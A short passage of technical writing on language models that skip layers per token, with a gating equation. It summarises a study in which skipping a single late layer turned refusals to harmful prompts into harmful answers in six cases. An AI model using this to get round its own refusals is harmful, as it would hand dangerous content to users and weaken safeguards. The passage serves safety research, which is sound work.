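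Other systems decide separately for each token whether to run a layer. If $\Delta_t^\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ would add at position $t$, the update is

$$h_t^{\ell}=h_t^{\ell-1}+z_t^{\ell}\,\Delta_t^{\ell}$$

where $z_t^\ell$ is 1 if the layer runs and 0 if the system skips it. Two tokens in the same reply can then have gone through different layers, so an experiment has to record which layers ran for each token.

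*SafeDepth* (2026) tested 200 harmful prompts in a model of this kind. For 62 of them, the state at layer 20 already indicated danger, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. These cases show that a single late layer can decide the outcome, but they are too few to show how often it does.
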